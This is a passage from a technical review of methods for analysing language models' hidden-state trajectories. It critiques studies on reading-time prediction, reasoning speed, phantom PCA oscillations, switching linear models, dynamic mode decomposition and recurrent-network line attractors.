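The hypothesis also suggests that readers slow down when a word takes the interpretation in a new direction. Elan Barenholtz tested this in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*. The paper measures extrapolation error, the distance between a word's GPT-2 vector and the point predicted by a straight line fitted to the vectors of the three preceding words.

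The first test used ten stories of about 1,000 words each, which 181 people had read one word at a time. Extrapolation error was almost uncorrelated with surprisal (0.044), and it predicted reading times after controlling for surprisal, word length, frequency, position in the text and the reading time of the previous word. But the effect was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in the error lengthened reading times by about 0.1%, or a third of a millisecond for a word read in 350 milliseconds. Compared with unsurprising words with a low extrapolation error, unsurprising words with a high error took 0.8% longer to read, and surprising words with a low error took about 4% longer.

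The second test used 24 sentences that mislead readers, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", with data from over 2,000 people. Extrapolation error improved the predictions in GPT-2 Small and Large, but only marginally in Medium. In Small's middle layer, fitting to three or seven preceding words helped, but fitting to five did not. The effect also weakened when the analysis allowed each sentence its own average reading time. The story results, however, also held in two Pythia models.

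What does the measure capture? Written out, the extrapolated point is

$$\hat x_t = \tfrac43 x_{t-1} + \tfrac13 x_{t-2} - \tfrac23 x_{t-3}$$

If the vectors vary independently around a common mean, the expected squared error is $(1 + \tfrac{16}{9} + \tfrac19 + \tfrac49)\,\sigma^2$. The previous word contributes 53% of this and the current word 30%. Extrapolation error may therefore partly measure how unusual the previous word was. This matters because difficult words are known to slow reading of the words after them. The previous word's reading time only partly controls for this effect. Also controlling for that word's surprisal and frequency would be a better test.

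Barenholtz also measured how long a direction lasts, using the absolute cosine between the fitted line and later steps. In layer 6 it was 0.44 for the step to the current word and 0.10 for the next step. Barenholtz compares both values with 0.029, the average for random vectors, and concludes that direction persists for a single step. But the fitted line and the step to the current word share the point $x_{t-1}$. Even if the points were independent, this overlap would give a cosine of −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value, and roughly 0.03 for the next step. With lines fitted to five words, independent points would give 0.45, and the measured value was 0.39. The apparent persistence is thus mostly an effect of the shared point, and taking absolute values hides the effect's negative sign.

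In the final layer, the absolute cosine between a step and the one three steps later was still 0.54. Shared endpoints can't explain this, but a few units with very large values might. If those units keep most of every step along one axis, forwards or backwards, absolute cosines are high however far apart the steps are in the sequence.

### Step size in correct and incorrect reasoning

Speed has received less attention than curvature. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, compared speed between correct and incorrect answers. In the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, steps were longer on average in correct answers, especially near the end and across many of the higher layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, the difference was small.

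They turned this into a score called StALT, a weighted average of speed over layers and tokens. At each token, a layer's weight depends on how much it changes the vector it receives:

$$W_{t,\ell} = \frac{\exp\big(\|h_t^{(\ell)}-h_t^{(\ell-1)}\|\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\|h_t^{(k)}-h_t^{(k-1)}\|\big)}$$

Because the weighting is exponential, a layer whose change is 5 units larger gets about 150 times the weight. In models with large activations, StALT is therefore close to the speed in a single layer.

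The table gives the AUROC of three scores for separating correct from incorrect answers. For length, shorter answers count as more likely to be correct. Values below 0.5 for speed mean that correct answers tended to have shorter steps.

| Model | MATH-500: length | MATH-500: mean speed | MATH-500: StALT | GPQA-Diamond: length | GPQA-Diamond: StALT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
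| Qwen3-4B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (not a reasoning model) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (not a reasoning model) | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Counting tokens distinguishes correct from incorrect answers about as well as StALT does, and it requires no access to activations. But for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT still separated correct from incorrect answers of similar length.

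Furuya and Tanimura also varied how much reasoning the model had to do. StALT rose when they switched on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode and fell, for both correct and incorrect answers, when they put worked solutions in the prompt. They take StALT as a sign of internal computation.

The difference in speed could also come from the text. The expected squared speed is $2\sigma^2(1-c_1)$, so speed rises whenever neighbouring tokens are less alike. Prompts and thinking modes change what a model writes, and an answer that repeats itself or runs through similar lines of algebra will have shorter steps than one that moves to new material. Running the finished answers through a different model, which did none of the reasoning, would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

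### Phantom oscillations in principal components

Researchers usually visualise a path by projecting it onto its first two or three principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. The projection is often a smooth arc or loop, which can look like a meaningful cycle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a pure random walk also produces such curves.

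The components of a series of $T$ vectors follow from the table of dot products between all pairs of positions. In a random walk whose steps have unit variance, any two different steps are almost perpendicular if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The dot product of the vectors at positions $s$ and $t$ is then simply the number of steps they share, $\min(s,t)$. This table is the same for every such walk, so all of them have the same components. After centring, the $k$-th component follows a cosine over the text, with a variance of $\lambda_k$:

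$$\cos\frac{\pi k t}{T}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,[1-\cos(\pi k/T)]} \approx \frac{T^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

Dividing by the total gives the $k$-th component a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, or 61%, 15%, 7% and 4% for the first four. The first component makes half a cycle over the text and the second a full cycle. Since $\cos 2a = 2\cos^2 a - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these predictions almost perfectly. The weights of an image-recognition network during training followed similar curves, but the first component had a larger share of the variance than in the random walk.

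Neuroscientists face the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn showing that smooth signals give oscillating components even if the signals themselves don't oscillate. They add that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in brain recordings, can find them where none exist.

Small differences in timing are another source. In an appendix, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers cells that all respond with the same bump $z(t)$, each shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. To a first approximation, cell $i$ follows

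$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

so a second component appears that follows the slope of the bump. Plotted together, the two form a loop. In brain data, such shifts can arise because researchers record cells in different sessions. Units in a language model share the same clock, but some may respond to an event one or two tokens later than others, with the same result.

The longer the correlations in an activation series last, the more prone it is to phantom curves. If the correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.9 and fades at a constant rate with distance, the first principal component of a 256-token text explains only about 8% of the variance. At 0.99, it explains about 40%. Phantom curves are therefore most likely in smoothed series, in averages over many texts and in short windows from slowly changing layers.

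The random walk also supplies baselines for measures of dimension. Hosseini and colleagues report that test walks on the grid had a lower effective dimension with a long context ($d = 1.37$) and a higher elongation ($d = 0.93$), defined as

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}, \qquad E = 1-\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

The four measures overlap, so they support each other less than they appear to. For seven tokens, the length used in the paper, independent points have an effective dimension of 6 and an elongation near 0, while a random walk has an effective dimension of 2.3 and an elongation of 0.74. A series that becomes more like a random walk will therefore have a smaller angle, a lower dimension and a higher elongation. The fourth measure, Menger curvature on steps of unit length, equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so it gives the same information as the angle.

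Anderson's best-known result is that the number of components needed for 95% of the variance in law fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one, which Anderson calls crystallisation of legal reasoning. But the paper defines this count using only the vector at the last prompt token of each problem, before any reasoning. Three of the eight conditions also gave exactly 501, even though their hidden sizes differed (4,096 and 8,192), which suggests that the procedure imposed a ceiling.

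An analyst who finds an arc or a loop can check whether it is more than a phantom:

| Check | Phantom oscillation | Real rhythm or sequence of stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the analysis on half the text | The cycle shrinks to half as many tokens | A rhythm keeps its period in tokens |
| Compare the first two components | Different frequencies, and about four times as much variance in the first | A rotation needs two components with the same frequency and similar variance |
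| Find where the second component turns | Halfway through the text, whatever happens there | At the same kind of event in each text |
| Project other texts onto the same axes | Little variance and no arc | The pattern reappears |
| Simulate a series with the same autocorrelation and no events | The same curves | The pattern is missing |

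## Fitting linear and switching state-space models

Step lengths, angles and principal components describe the path of a language model's activations. A state-space model also specifies a rule that generates each vector from the one before. An analyst can read decay times and rotation periods from the fitted rule and compare the rules fitted to two language models. But a transformer layer does not follow such a rule from one position to the next, and activations have so many units that a linear rule can fit almost any sequence.

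### The linear model and its eigenvalues

The simplest rule multiplies the current vector by a fixed matrix $A$ and adds a constant and some noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

In a language model, the noise term $\varepsilon_t$ mostly represents the new token, which $x_t$ can't fully predict. A full state-space model treats $x_t$ as hidden and adds a second equation, $y_t = Cx_t + d + w_t$, for the observed values. In brain recordings, $w_t$ includes measurement noise. Activations have no measurement noise, so $w_t$ is whatever the smaller hidden state doesn't capture. The language-model studies below omit the second equation and treat the activations, either as they are or reduced to fewer dimensions, as the state.

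The eigenvalues of $A$ describe what happens to a disturbance if no further noise arrives. Along an eigenvector, $A$ only multiplies the state by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the state rotates. With $\lambda = |\lambda|e^{i\omega}$,

$$\text{decay time} = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}, \qquad \text{rotation period} = \frac{2\pi}{|\omega|}$$

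both in tokens. The decay time is how long a disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its size. A magnitude above 1 means growth, and a negative real eigenvalue means alternation with a period of two tokens.

Take, for example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.78 & -0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns a vector by 30° and shortens it by 10%. Its eigenvalues are $0.9\,e^{\pm i\pi/6}$, so the period is 12 tokens and the decay time 9.5. A state that starts at (1, 0) is at (0, 0.73) after three tokens, at (−0.53, 0) after six and at (0.28, 0) after twelve.

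Least squares gives $A = C_1C_0^{-1}$, where $C_0$ is the covariance of the vectors and $C_1$ is the covariance between each vector and the one before it. The fit therefore uses only the covariances at lags 0 and 1, including those between different units. If the linear rule is correct, the covariance at lag 10 should be $A^{10}C_0$, which an analyst can check against the data. For a stationary series, the formula can't produce an eigenvalue larger than 1 in magnitude, so finding only decaying or steady modes is not evidence that the language model damps disturbances.

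### Why a linear map fits almost anything

GPT-2-medium has 1,024 units per layer. At each layer, a text of 256 tokens gives 255 pairs of successive vectors, while the matrix $A$ has 1,048,576 entries. If the first 255 vectors are linearly independent, as they almost always are, some $A$ maps each of them exactly onto its successor. If the vectors are shuffled, another $A$ fits the new order exactly too. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, is 1 in both cases, so it gives no information about the model.

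A matrix that fits the data exactly can predict new data worse than guessing the mean does. For independent random vectors, the smallest matrix that fits all 255 pairs has an expected squared error on new pairs of $1 + 255/768 = 1.33$ times the variance. Guessing the mean gives 1, so the held-out $R^2$ is about −0.33. Reducing the vectors to 40 principal components prevents an exact fit, but 255 pairs of pure noise still give an $R^2$ of about 0.16 on the data used for fitting. Only error on held-out texts is therefore a valid measure of the fit, provided the principal components are also computed without those texts.

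A good held-out $R^2$ can come from differences between texts. Suppose each text has its own average vector, the sentences within it vary independently around that average, and differences between texts make up a fraction $f$ of the variance. The best linear rule is then $A = fI$, with an $R^2$ of $f^2$. For $f = 0.71$, the analyst would find an $R^2$ of 0.5 and a decay time of about three sentences, even though the order of the sentences doesn't matter. The analyst can detect this by shuffling the sentences within each text, which leaves the $R^2$ the same.

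### Switching between several linear rules

A text that sets up a problem, calculates and then checks the answer may not follow a single rule throughout. A switching model allows for this with a hidden regime $z_t$, a whole number from 1 to $K$ that selects the matrix. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, give the standard form:

$$P(z_{t+1}=j \mid z_t=i) = T_{ij}, \qquad x_{t+1} = A_{z_{t+1}}x_t + b_{z_{t+1}} + \varepsilon_t$$

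The noise may also have a different covariance in each regime. When $x_t$ is observed directly, the usual way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation:

1. Reduce the activations to a few dimensions, choose $K$ and assign every step provisionally to a regime, for example by clustering.
2. Fit $A_k$ and $b_k$ to the steps in each regime by least squares, and estimate the noise from the errors.
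3. Compute the probability of each regime at each step. A forward pass through the text collects evidence from earlier steps, and a backward pass adds evidence from later ones.
4. Refit every regime, weighting each step by its probability of belonging there, and re-estimate $T$ from the expected number of switches.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the likelihood stops rising. The result depends on the starting assignment, so try several.
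6. Repeat for other values of $K$. Choose the one with the best held-out likelihood or the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), $-2\ln L + p\ln N$, where $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of steps.

The backward pass in step 3 uses $x_{t+1}$ to decide which regime applied, so a prediction of $x_{t+1}$ from that regime already depends on $x_{t+1}$. For a single unit of pure noise, choosing between two constants in this way explains up to 64% of the variance. The effect is smaller in many dimensions, but a fair test of prediction still requires inferring the regime from earlier time steps only.

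In the standard model, a regime that continues with probability 0.8 lasts five steps on average, regardless of the state $x_t$. Linderman and colleagues let the switching probabilities depend on $x_t$ as well as on the current regime. They simulated a point that circles an oval track, with a different rule for each part of the track. The standard model switched at random times and produced trajectories unlike the original ones, while the extended model learned where to switch. This extension could suit reasoning, where reaching an answer may trigger a check, but the two studies of reasoning below use the standard model.

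### Four regimes in written reasoning

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a switching model to the step-by-step reasoning that eight language models wrote on question-answering benchmarks. They recorded the final layer's activations at the end of each sentence, which gave about 9,800 traces and 40,000 transitions, or roughly four per trace. They dropped transitions in which the activations changed very little and kept 40 principal components, which explained about half the variance.

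A single linear map had an $R^2$ of about 0.51. Its errors formed several clusters, which they took as a sign of distinct regimes, and BIC and a related criterion suggested four. On held-out traces, the switching model reached 0.68 according to the text of the paper and 0.74 according to its comparison of variants:

| Variant | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
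| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
| Single linear map | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a constant | 0.35 |

The gain from 0.58 to 0.74 is the main evidence for switching, but information from later sentences may have inflated it. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities using states up to the current sentence, yet they compute them with the forward–backward method, which also uses later states.

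They interpret the regimes as phases such as decomposing a problem, synthesising an answer or getting stuck in a failure loop. The data came from several models and benchmarks, so a regime could equally correspond to a type of question or a model with larger activations. Differences between traces could also produce much of the linear fit. By the formula above, an $R^2$ of 0.51 can arise without any dynamics if 71% of the variance lies between traces.

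A transfer test supports the same conclusion. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B's activations on arithmetic problems had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on those problems, 0.65 on the same language model's answers to another benchmark, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B's arithmetic. The two language models' activations have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes, so a matrix learned from one has no obvious meaning in the other. The transfer may reflect little more than the tendency of successive sentences to resemble each other.

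A further experiment tracked how strongly Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT endorsed a false claim when misleading prompts were inserted into their reasoning. A switching model with three regimes predicted the final verdict correctly in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma, compared with 55% and 52% for a linear model. However, a classifier given only the misleading prompts might do as well, since they are visible in the text.

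### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used switching models to study what changes when a base model becomes a reasoning model. They compared four pairs of base and reasoning models on four benchmarks, again with one vector per sentence, but mostly from middle and final layers. They reduced the dimension of these vectors with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains a small network to place neighbouring time steps close together and distant ones far apart.

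The table shows three of their measures, averaged over benchmarks, first for the base model and then for the reasoning model. The effective number of regimes gives less weight to rarely used regimes. Persistence is the share of sentences that stay in the previous sentence's regime. Distance from uniform measures how far the switching probabilities are from complete randomness. The last column equals persistence minus the reciprocal of the effective number of regimes.

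| Model pair | Effective regimes | Persistence | Distance from uniform | Persistence − 1/regimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

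Harrasse and colleagues emphasise the distance from uniform, which rises in every pair, and describe this as more differentiated transition structure. But the last two columns are nearly identical. If a regime continues with probability $p$ and otherwise switches to any of the others at random, its distance from uniform is exactly $p - 1/K$. The measure therefore adds almost no information beyond persistence and the number of regimes, and it provides no evidence that reasoning models move between regimes in a more particular order. A fourth measure, the spectral gap, is smaller when the regimes mix more slowly, and it falls in every pair, for example from 0.20 to 0.10 for Llama. In the same simple case it equals $(1-p)K/(K-1)$, so longer stays and additional regimes would each lower it.

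The number of regimes BIC selects depends on how much data there is. BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the benefit of a small but real improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of steps. Reasoning models typically write longer traces, so BIC can select more regimes for them even if the underlying dynamics are equally complex.

The evidence on persistence is better. In one control, the researchers fixed $K$ at 5 and used only arithmetic problems that both models in a pair had solved. The average stay in a regime was longer in the reasoning model than in the base model, at 4.7 sentences against 2.2 in the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and 8.7 against 2.9 in the 14-billion pair. In another control, they trained CEBRA without its bias towards neighbouring sentences. Persistence remained higher in the reasoning model in all 12 combinations tested,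 although it often fell sharply in the base model, for example from 0.74 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-14B on arithmetic.

Neither control gives the two models the same text. A reasoning model that spreads one calculation over eight short sentences will stay in a "calculation" regime for longer than a base model that uses three. Replaying the same finished traces through both models would show whether they still differ when the text is the same.

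The regimes correspond to kinds of sentence. Another language model labelled the sentences by function, and one regime of the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model contained 78% of those that managed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. This makes the regimes interpretable, but it also means an analyst might recover much of the regime structure from the text alone.

On two mathematics benchmarks, switching raised the $R^2$ only modestly over a single linear map, by 0.06 to 0.12 in base models and by 0.04 to 0.06 in reasoning models. The gain was smaller in the reasoning model in all six comparisons, which fits poorly with the idea that reasoning models have richer regimes. With the sentences shuffled, the switching model did worse than the linear one, so sentence order matters.

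Swapping the regime labels after fitting made prediction much worse. We should expect this with any clusters, because the procedure fitted each matrix to the steps in its own cluster. The swap changes only the fitted state-space model, not the language model.

### Steering with the fitted regimes

A second experiment did alter the language model's activations. Every 20 tokens, Harrasse and colleagues assigned the base model's current activation to the nearest regime of the reasoning model and looked up the most likely next regime. They then pushed the activation towards what that regime's rule predicted. They tested this steering on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60% of 50 such arithmetic problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 46% of 30. On other benchmarks, the success rates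 were 22–33%.

Fresh unsteered attempts are the right baseline, because comparing with zero exaggerates the effect of steering. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 43% chance of failing all eight initial attempts, which puts the problem in the set. It then has a 57% chance of solving that problem at least once in eight more attempts without any steering.

The push also probably doesn't transplant a sequence of regimes. With persistence around 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so the push mostly keeps the model in its current regime. The procedure then rescales the push to a fixed length, even when the predicted change is small. Comparing it with a push of the same length in a random direction would show whether the direction matters.

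The researchers put the regimes to more practical use by choosing between unfinished answers. They scored each regime by how often it occurred in wrong answers, had the model generate four openings per problem, and continued the one with the best overall score. This beat a majority vote over complete answers in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. The regimes can help flag likely wrong answers in this way even if they only reflect the kind of text the model is writing.

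### Dynamic mode decomposition and the Koopman operator

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid mechanics, fits a single linear map and splits the series into its eigenvectors, called modes. The steps are:

1. Put the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}$ into the columns of a matrix $X$ and their successors $x_2, \dots, x_T$ into $X'$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $X \approx U\Sigma V^*$ and keep the $r$ largest components.
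3. Form the small matrix $\tilde A = U^*X'V\Sigma^{-1}$, which is the best linear map within those components.
4. Find its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and eigenvectors, and convert the eigenvectors back into patterns $\phi_j$ over all units.

The series is then approximately a sum of patterns that each grow, fade or oscillate at their own rate:

$$x_t \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} a_j\,\lambda_j^{\,t-1}\,\phi_j$$

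The Koopman operator explains how a linear method can describe a nonlinear system. Suppose the system follows $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. The operator acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself, and turns a function $g$ into its value one step later:

$$(\mathcal K g)(x) = g(F(x))$$

The Koopman operator, defined by $\mathcal Kg(x) = g(F(x))$, is linear in $g$ even if $F$ is not. For example, the rule $F(x) = x^2$ is nonlinear, but for positive $x$ it doubles $\ln x$, so $g(x) = \ln x$ satisfies $\mathcal Kg = 2g$. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) approximates the operator using only the units' own values as functions, and extended versions add nonlinear functions of those values.

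The theory requires a rule $F$ that determines the next state from the current one. The vectors of one transformer layer have no such rule, so a DMD fit to that layer's activation series is a regression, and its eigenvalues don't approximate the spectrum of an operator that the layer implements.

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied DMD from layer to layer. On five subjects, their linear map predicted the next layer's vector with a relative error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for a baseline that assumes the vector doesn't change. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore came from the similarity of neighbouring layers, and the fitted map reduced the baseline's error by about 22%. Studies over token positions also need this baseline.

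### Ranking tokens by their modes

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) used DMD over token positions to find the words responsible for a classification. They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to detect sentiment, hate speech and fake news. For each text, they recorded the MLP outputs of one layer, subtracted the vector that the prompt produces without a text, and kept the five strongest modes. A token's score is the size of the change in activation at that token, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, along those modes.

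Joshi and colleagues first compared the top-ranked tokens with words that GPT-4.1 had picked as important, on 1,000 texts per task. DMD recovered 64–76% of these words. PCA, which ignores the order of the vectors when it finds its directions, recovered 60–74% with the same scoring. DMD was ahead in ten of twelve comparisons, tied in one and behind in one, and the gap was never more than seven points. Since the DMD figures are the best of four variants in each setting, the contribution of the dynamics is small at best. Agreement with GPT-4.1 also does not show that the classifier used those words.

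A masking test addresses the second problem. The researchers blanked out the top-ranked tokens and measured how many percentage points the classifier's accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found tokens the classifier relied on. Integrated gradients, the third method in the table, estimates each token's influence from the model's gradients.

| Task and model | DMD | PCA | Integrated gradients |
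| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative sentiment, Llama | 12.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative sentiment, Qwen | 10.8 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| Negative sentiment, Mistral | 17.8 | 19.8 | 26.8 |
| Positive sentiment, Llama | 19.3 | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Positive sentiment, Qwen | 25.4 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Positive sentiment, Mistral | 21.7 | 20.3 | 8.5 |
| Hate speech, Llama | 45.5 | 56.9 | 50.7 |
| Hate speech, Qwen | 44.3 | 47.8 | 57.0 |
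| Hate speech, Mistral | 44.5 | 51.2 | 34.8 |

DMD came first in two of the nine cases and last in four, and PCA beat it in seven. So taking order into account did not help on the test that involves the classifier itself.

Joshi and colleagues also report that the fitted map reconstructs the activations with an error of 6–13%, and conclude that a linear approximation of the model is quite accurate. But the texts had 15 to 100 tokens and the vectors had thousands of units, so a linear map could fit any such sequence. They also measured the error on the same texts they used to fit the map, and part of it probably comes from components that the method dropped.

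The eigenvalues are equally uninformative here. The researchers found modes that decay and modes that keep oscillating in every sentence they examined. But a full fit to 51 independent random vectors of 3,072 numbers produces similar modes. Most of its 50 eigenvalues have magnitudes between 0.9 and 1, with angles spread around the whole circle. The map has to take the first vector through all the others in turn, which it can only do with slowly fading oscillations at many frequencies.

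### Eigenvalues as a training signal

In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the eigenvalues in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can verify. Such training tends to make a model repeat a narrow range of solutions. They passed the last layer's activations through a small learned network, fitted a linear map from each token to the next and computed the variance of the eigenvalues' magnitudes. During training, they rewarded a larger variance, but only for answers that scored above their group's average.

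Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, training with the variance reward gave a mean score of 50.8 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.6 for standard training of the same kind. (The published averages are 43.5 and 34.8 because they divide the sum of six scores by seven.) Making the variance reward ten times stronger than its best setting harmed performance, and rewarding variance regardless of answer quality made training collapse.

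These results show that the variance is a useful training signal, which it could be even if the fitted map doesn't describe how the model works. The method also made the model's word choices more random, and more varied text would itself change the eigenvalues. But methods that target word choice directly did worse on most benchmarks.

### What a good fit establishes

A simple case shows how a linear rule can be exactly right and still not be the rule the model follows. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly, so that its output at position $t$ is the average of the values $u_1, \dots, u_t$ from the layer below. Then

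$$h_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,h_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,u_{t+1}$$

Around position 100, a fit would give $A \approx 0.99\,I$ and a decay time of about 100 tokens. But the head doesn't use $h_{100}$ to compute $h_{101}$; it averages all the values again. Replacing $h_{100}$ with zeros would therefore leave $h_{101}$ unchanged, whereas the fitted rule predicts that it would almost vanish. The matrix reflects the values that both vectors average. The decay time would be about 200 tokens at position 200, so it isn't a property of the head. Recurrent layers such as linear attention do pass a state along, and the analyst can read the update from their weights.

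If a linear model predicts the next activation vector in held-out texts better than both the text's average vector and a copy of the current vector, the current vector contains linear information about the next one beyond a shared topic. The model's eigenvalues then show how quickly that information fades in different directions. If a switching model that infers regimes only from past activations predicts better still, the relation between successive vectors changes along the text in a way that can be inferred from earlier activations.

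Even if it is not causal, such a model can flag steps that depart from the usual pattern, or generate artificial series with the same linear correlations as the real one, for testing whether the real series has nonlinear structure. To see how much of the fit comes from the language itself, an analyst can fit the same model to the input word vectors and compare the held-out errors.

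## Fixed points, attractors and chaos

Unlike a transformer layer, a recurrent network computes each state from the previous one, so researchers can analyse its update rule directly. They can study where the state settles if no new input arrives, or how fast two nearly identical states drift apart. Researchers now ask the same questions about transformers that generate text, and the answers depend on whether the model feeds back a single token or a whole vector.

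### Fixed points and the line attractor

A fixed point is a state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for fixed points in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs among them, on three collections of reviews. Write the trained update rule as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the vector for the current word. The search has these steps:

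1. Pick a state $h$ that the network visited while reading real reviews.
2. Set the input to zero and adjust $h$ by gradient descent to minimise $q = \frac1N\|h - F(h,0)\|^2$, where $N$ is the number of units.
3. Accept the result as a fixed point $h^*$ if $q$ is below $10^{-8}$, and repeat from other starting states.
4. At each $h^*$, compute the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state, and the matrix $B$ of derivatives with respect to the input.

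Near a fixed point, the displacement $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ follows a linear rule:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

Unlike a fitted matrix, $J$ comes from the computation itself. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_a$ show how long the network remembers a word. A word read $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,(\ell_a\cdot Bx)$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly the word enters mode $a$, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it.

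The search found about 500 fixed points per network, lying along a curve aligned with the readout direction. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a decay time of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. By the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, the first word keeps 84% of its effect on the slowest mode and 17% on the next two. Words like "great" and "horrible" pushed the state in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words barely moved it. When the input stopped, the state came nearly to rest within a few steps.

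Neuroscientists call this arrangement a line attractor. The state returns to the line if pushed off it, but stays at whatever point along the line the last word moved it to, so its position serves as a running total. The attractor is approximate because the largest eigenvalue is about 0.999 rather than 1, so the total slowly fades.

Such a network mostly counts positive and negative words, which explains most of its accuracy. A classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four recurrent networks.

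The linear rule is less useful for simulating the network. Using the nearest fixed point at each step, it predicted the next state with an error of about 10% of the state's length. Predicting no change might be nearly as accurate, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report that baseline. The errors added up over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original did.

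### How the network handles "not bad"

Counting words can't explain how a network correctly classifies phrases like "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) began *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* by measuring how much such phrases matter. They shuffled the words of each Yelp review, which lowered the accuracy of their best network by about 4%, to roughly the level of a classifier that ignores word order.

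They then built a toy language with five words worth −2 to 2 points, a word that doubles the next value and a word that reverses the sign of the next four. A network trained to keep the running total again had a line attractor. The doubling word pushed the state off the line for one step and the reversing word for four, exactly as long as each applied.

To find modifiers in real reviews, they looked for words that change how the network processes the next word. For each of the 10,000 commonest words, they compared the input matrix $B$ just after the word with $B$ on the line. Large changes followed "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning". The effect of a modifier on a later word $x$ is

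$$w\cdot\big(B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{line}}\big)\,x$$

where $w$ is the direction the output reads. After "not", this was negative for positive words and positive for negative ones. After "extremely", it strengthened both.

Each modifier word's push on the network's activity faded over 5 to 10 words. Two directions captured 96% of the variation between these pushes, but neither appeared in the first two principal components of the activity. The usual plot of those two components would therefore show the running total but not the negation. Adding modifier effects to the word-counting classifier recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage over it.

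### Measuring how fast states separate

The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how fast two nearby states move apart. A small initial distance $d_0$ grows or shrinks roughly as

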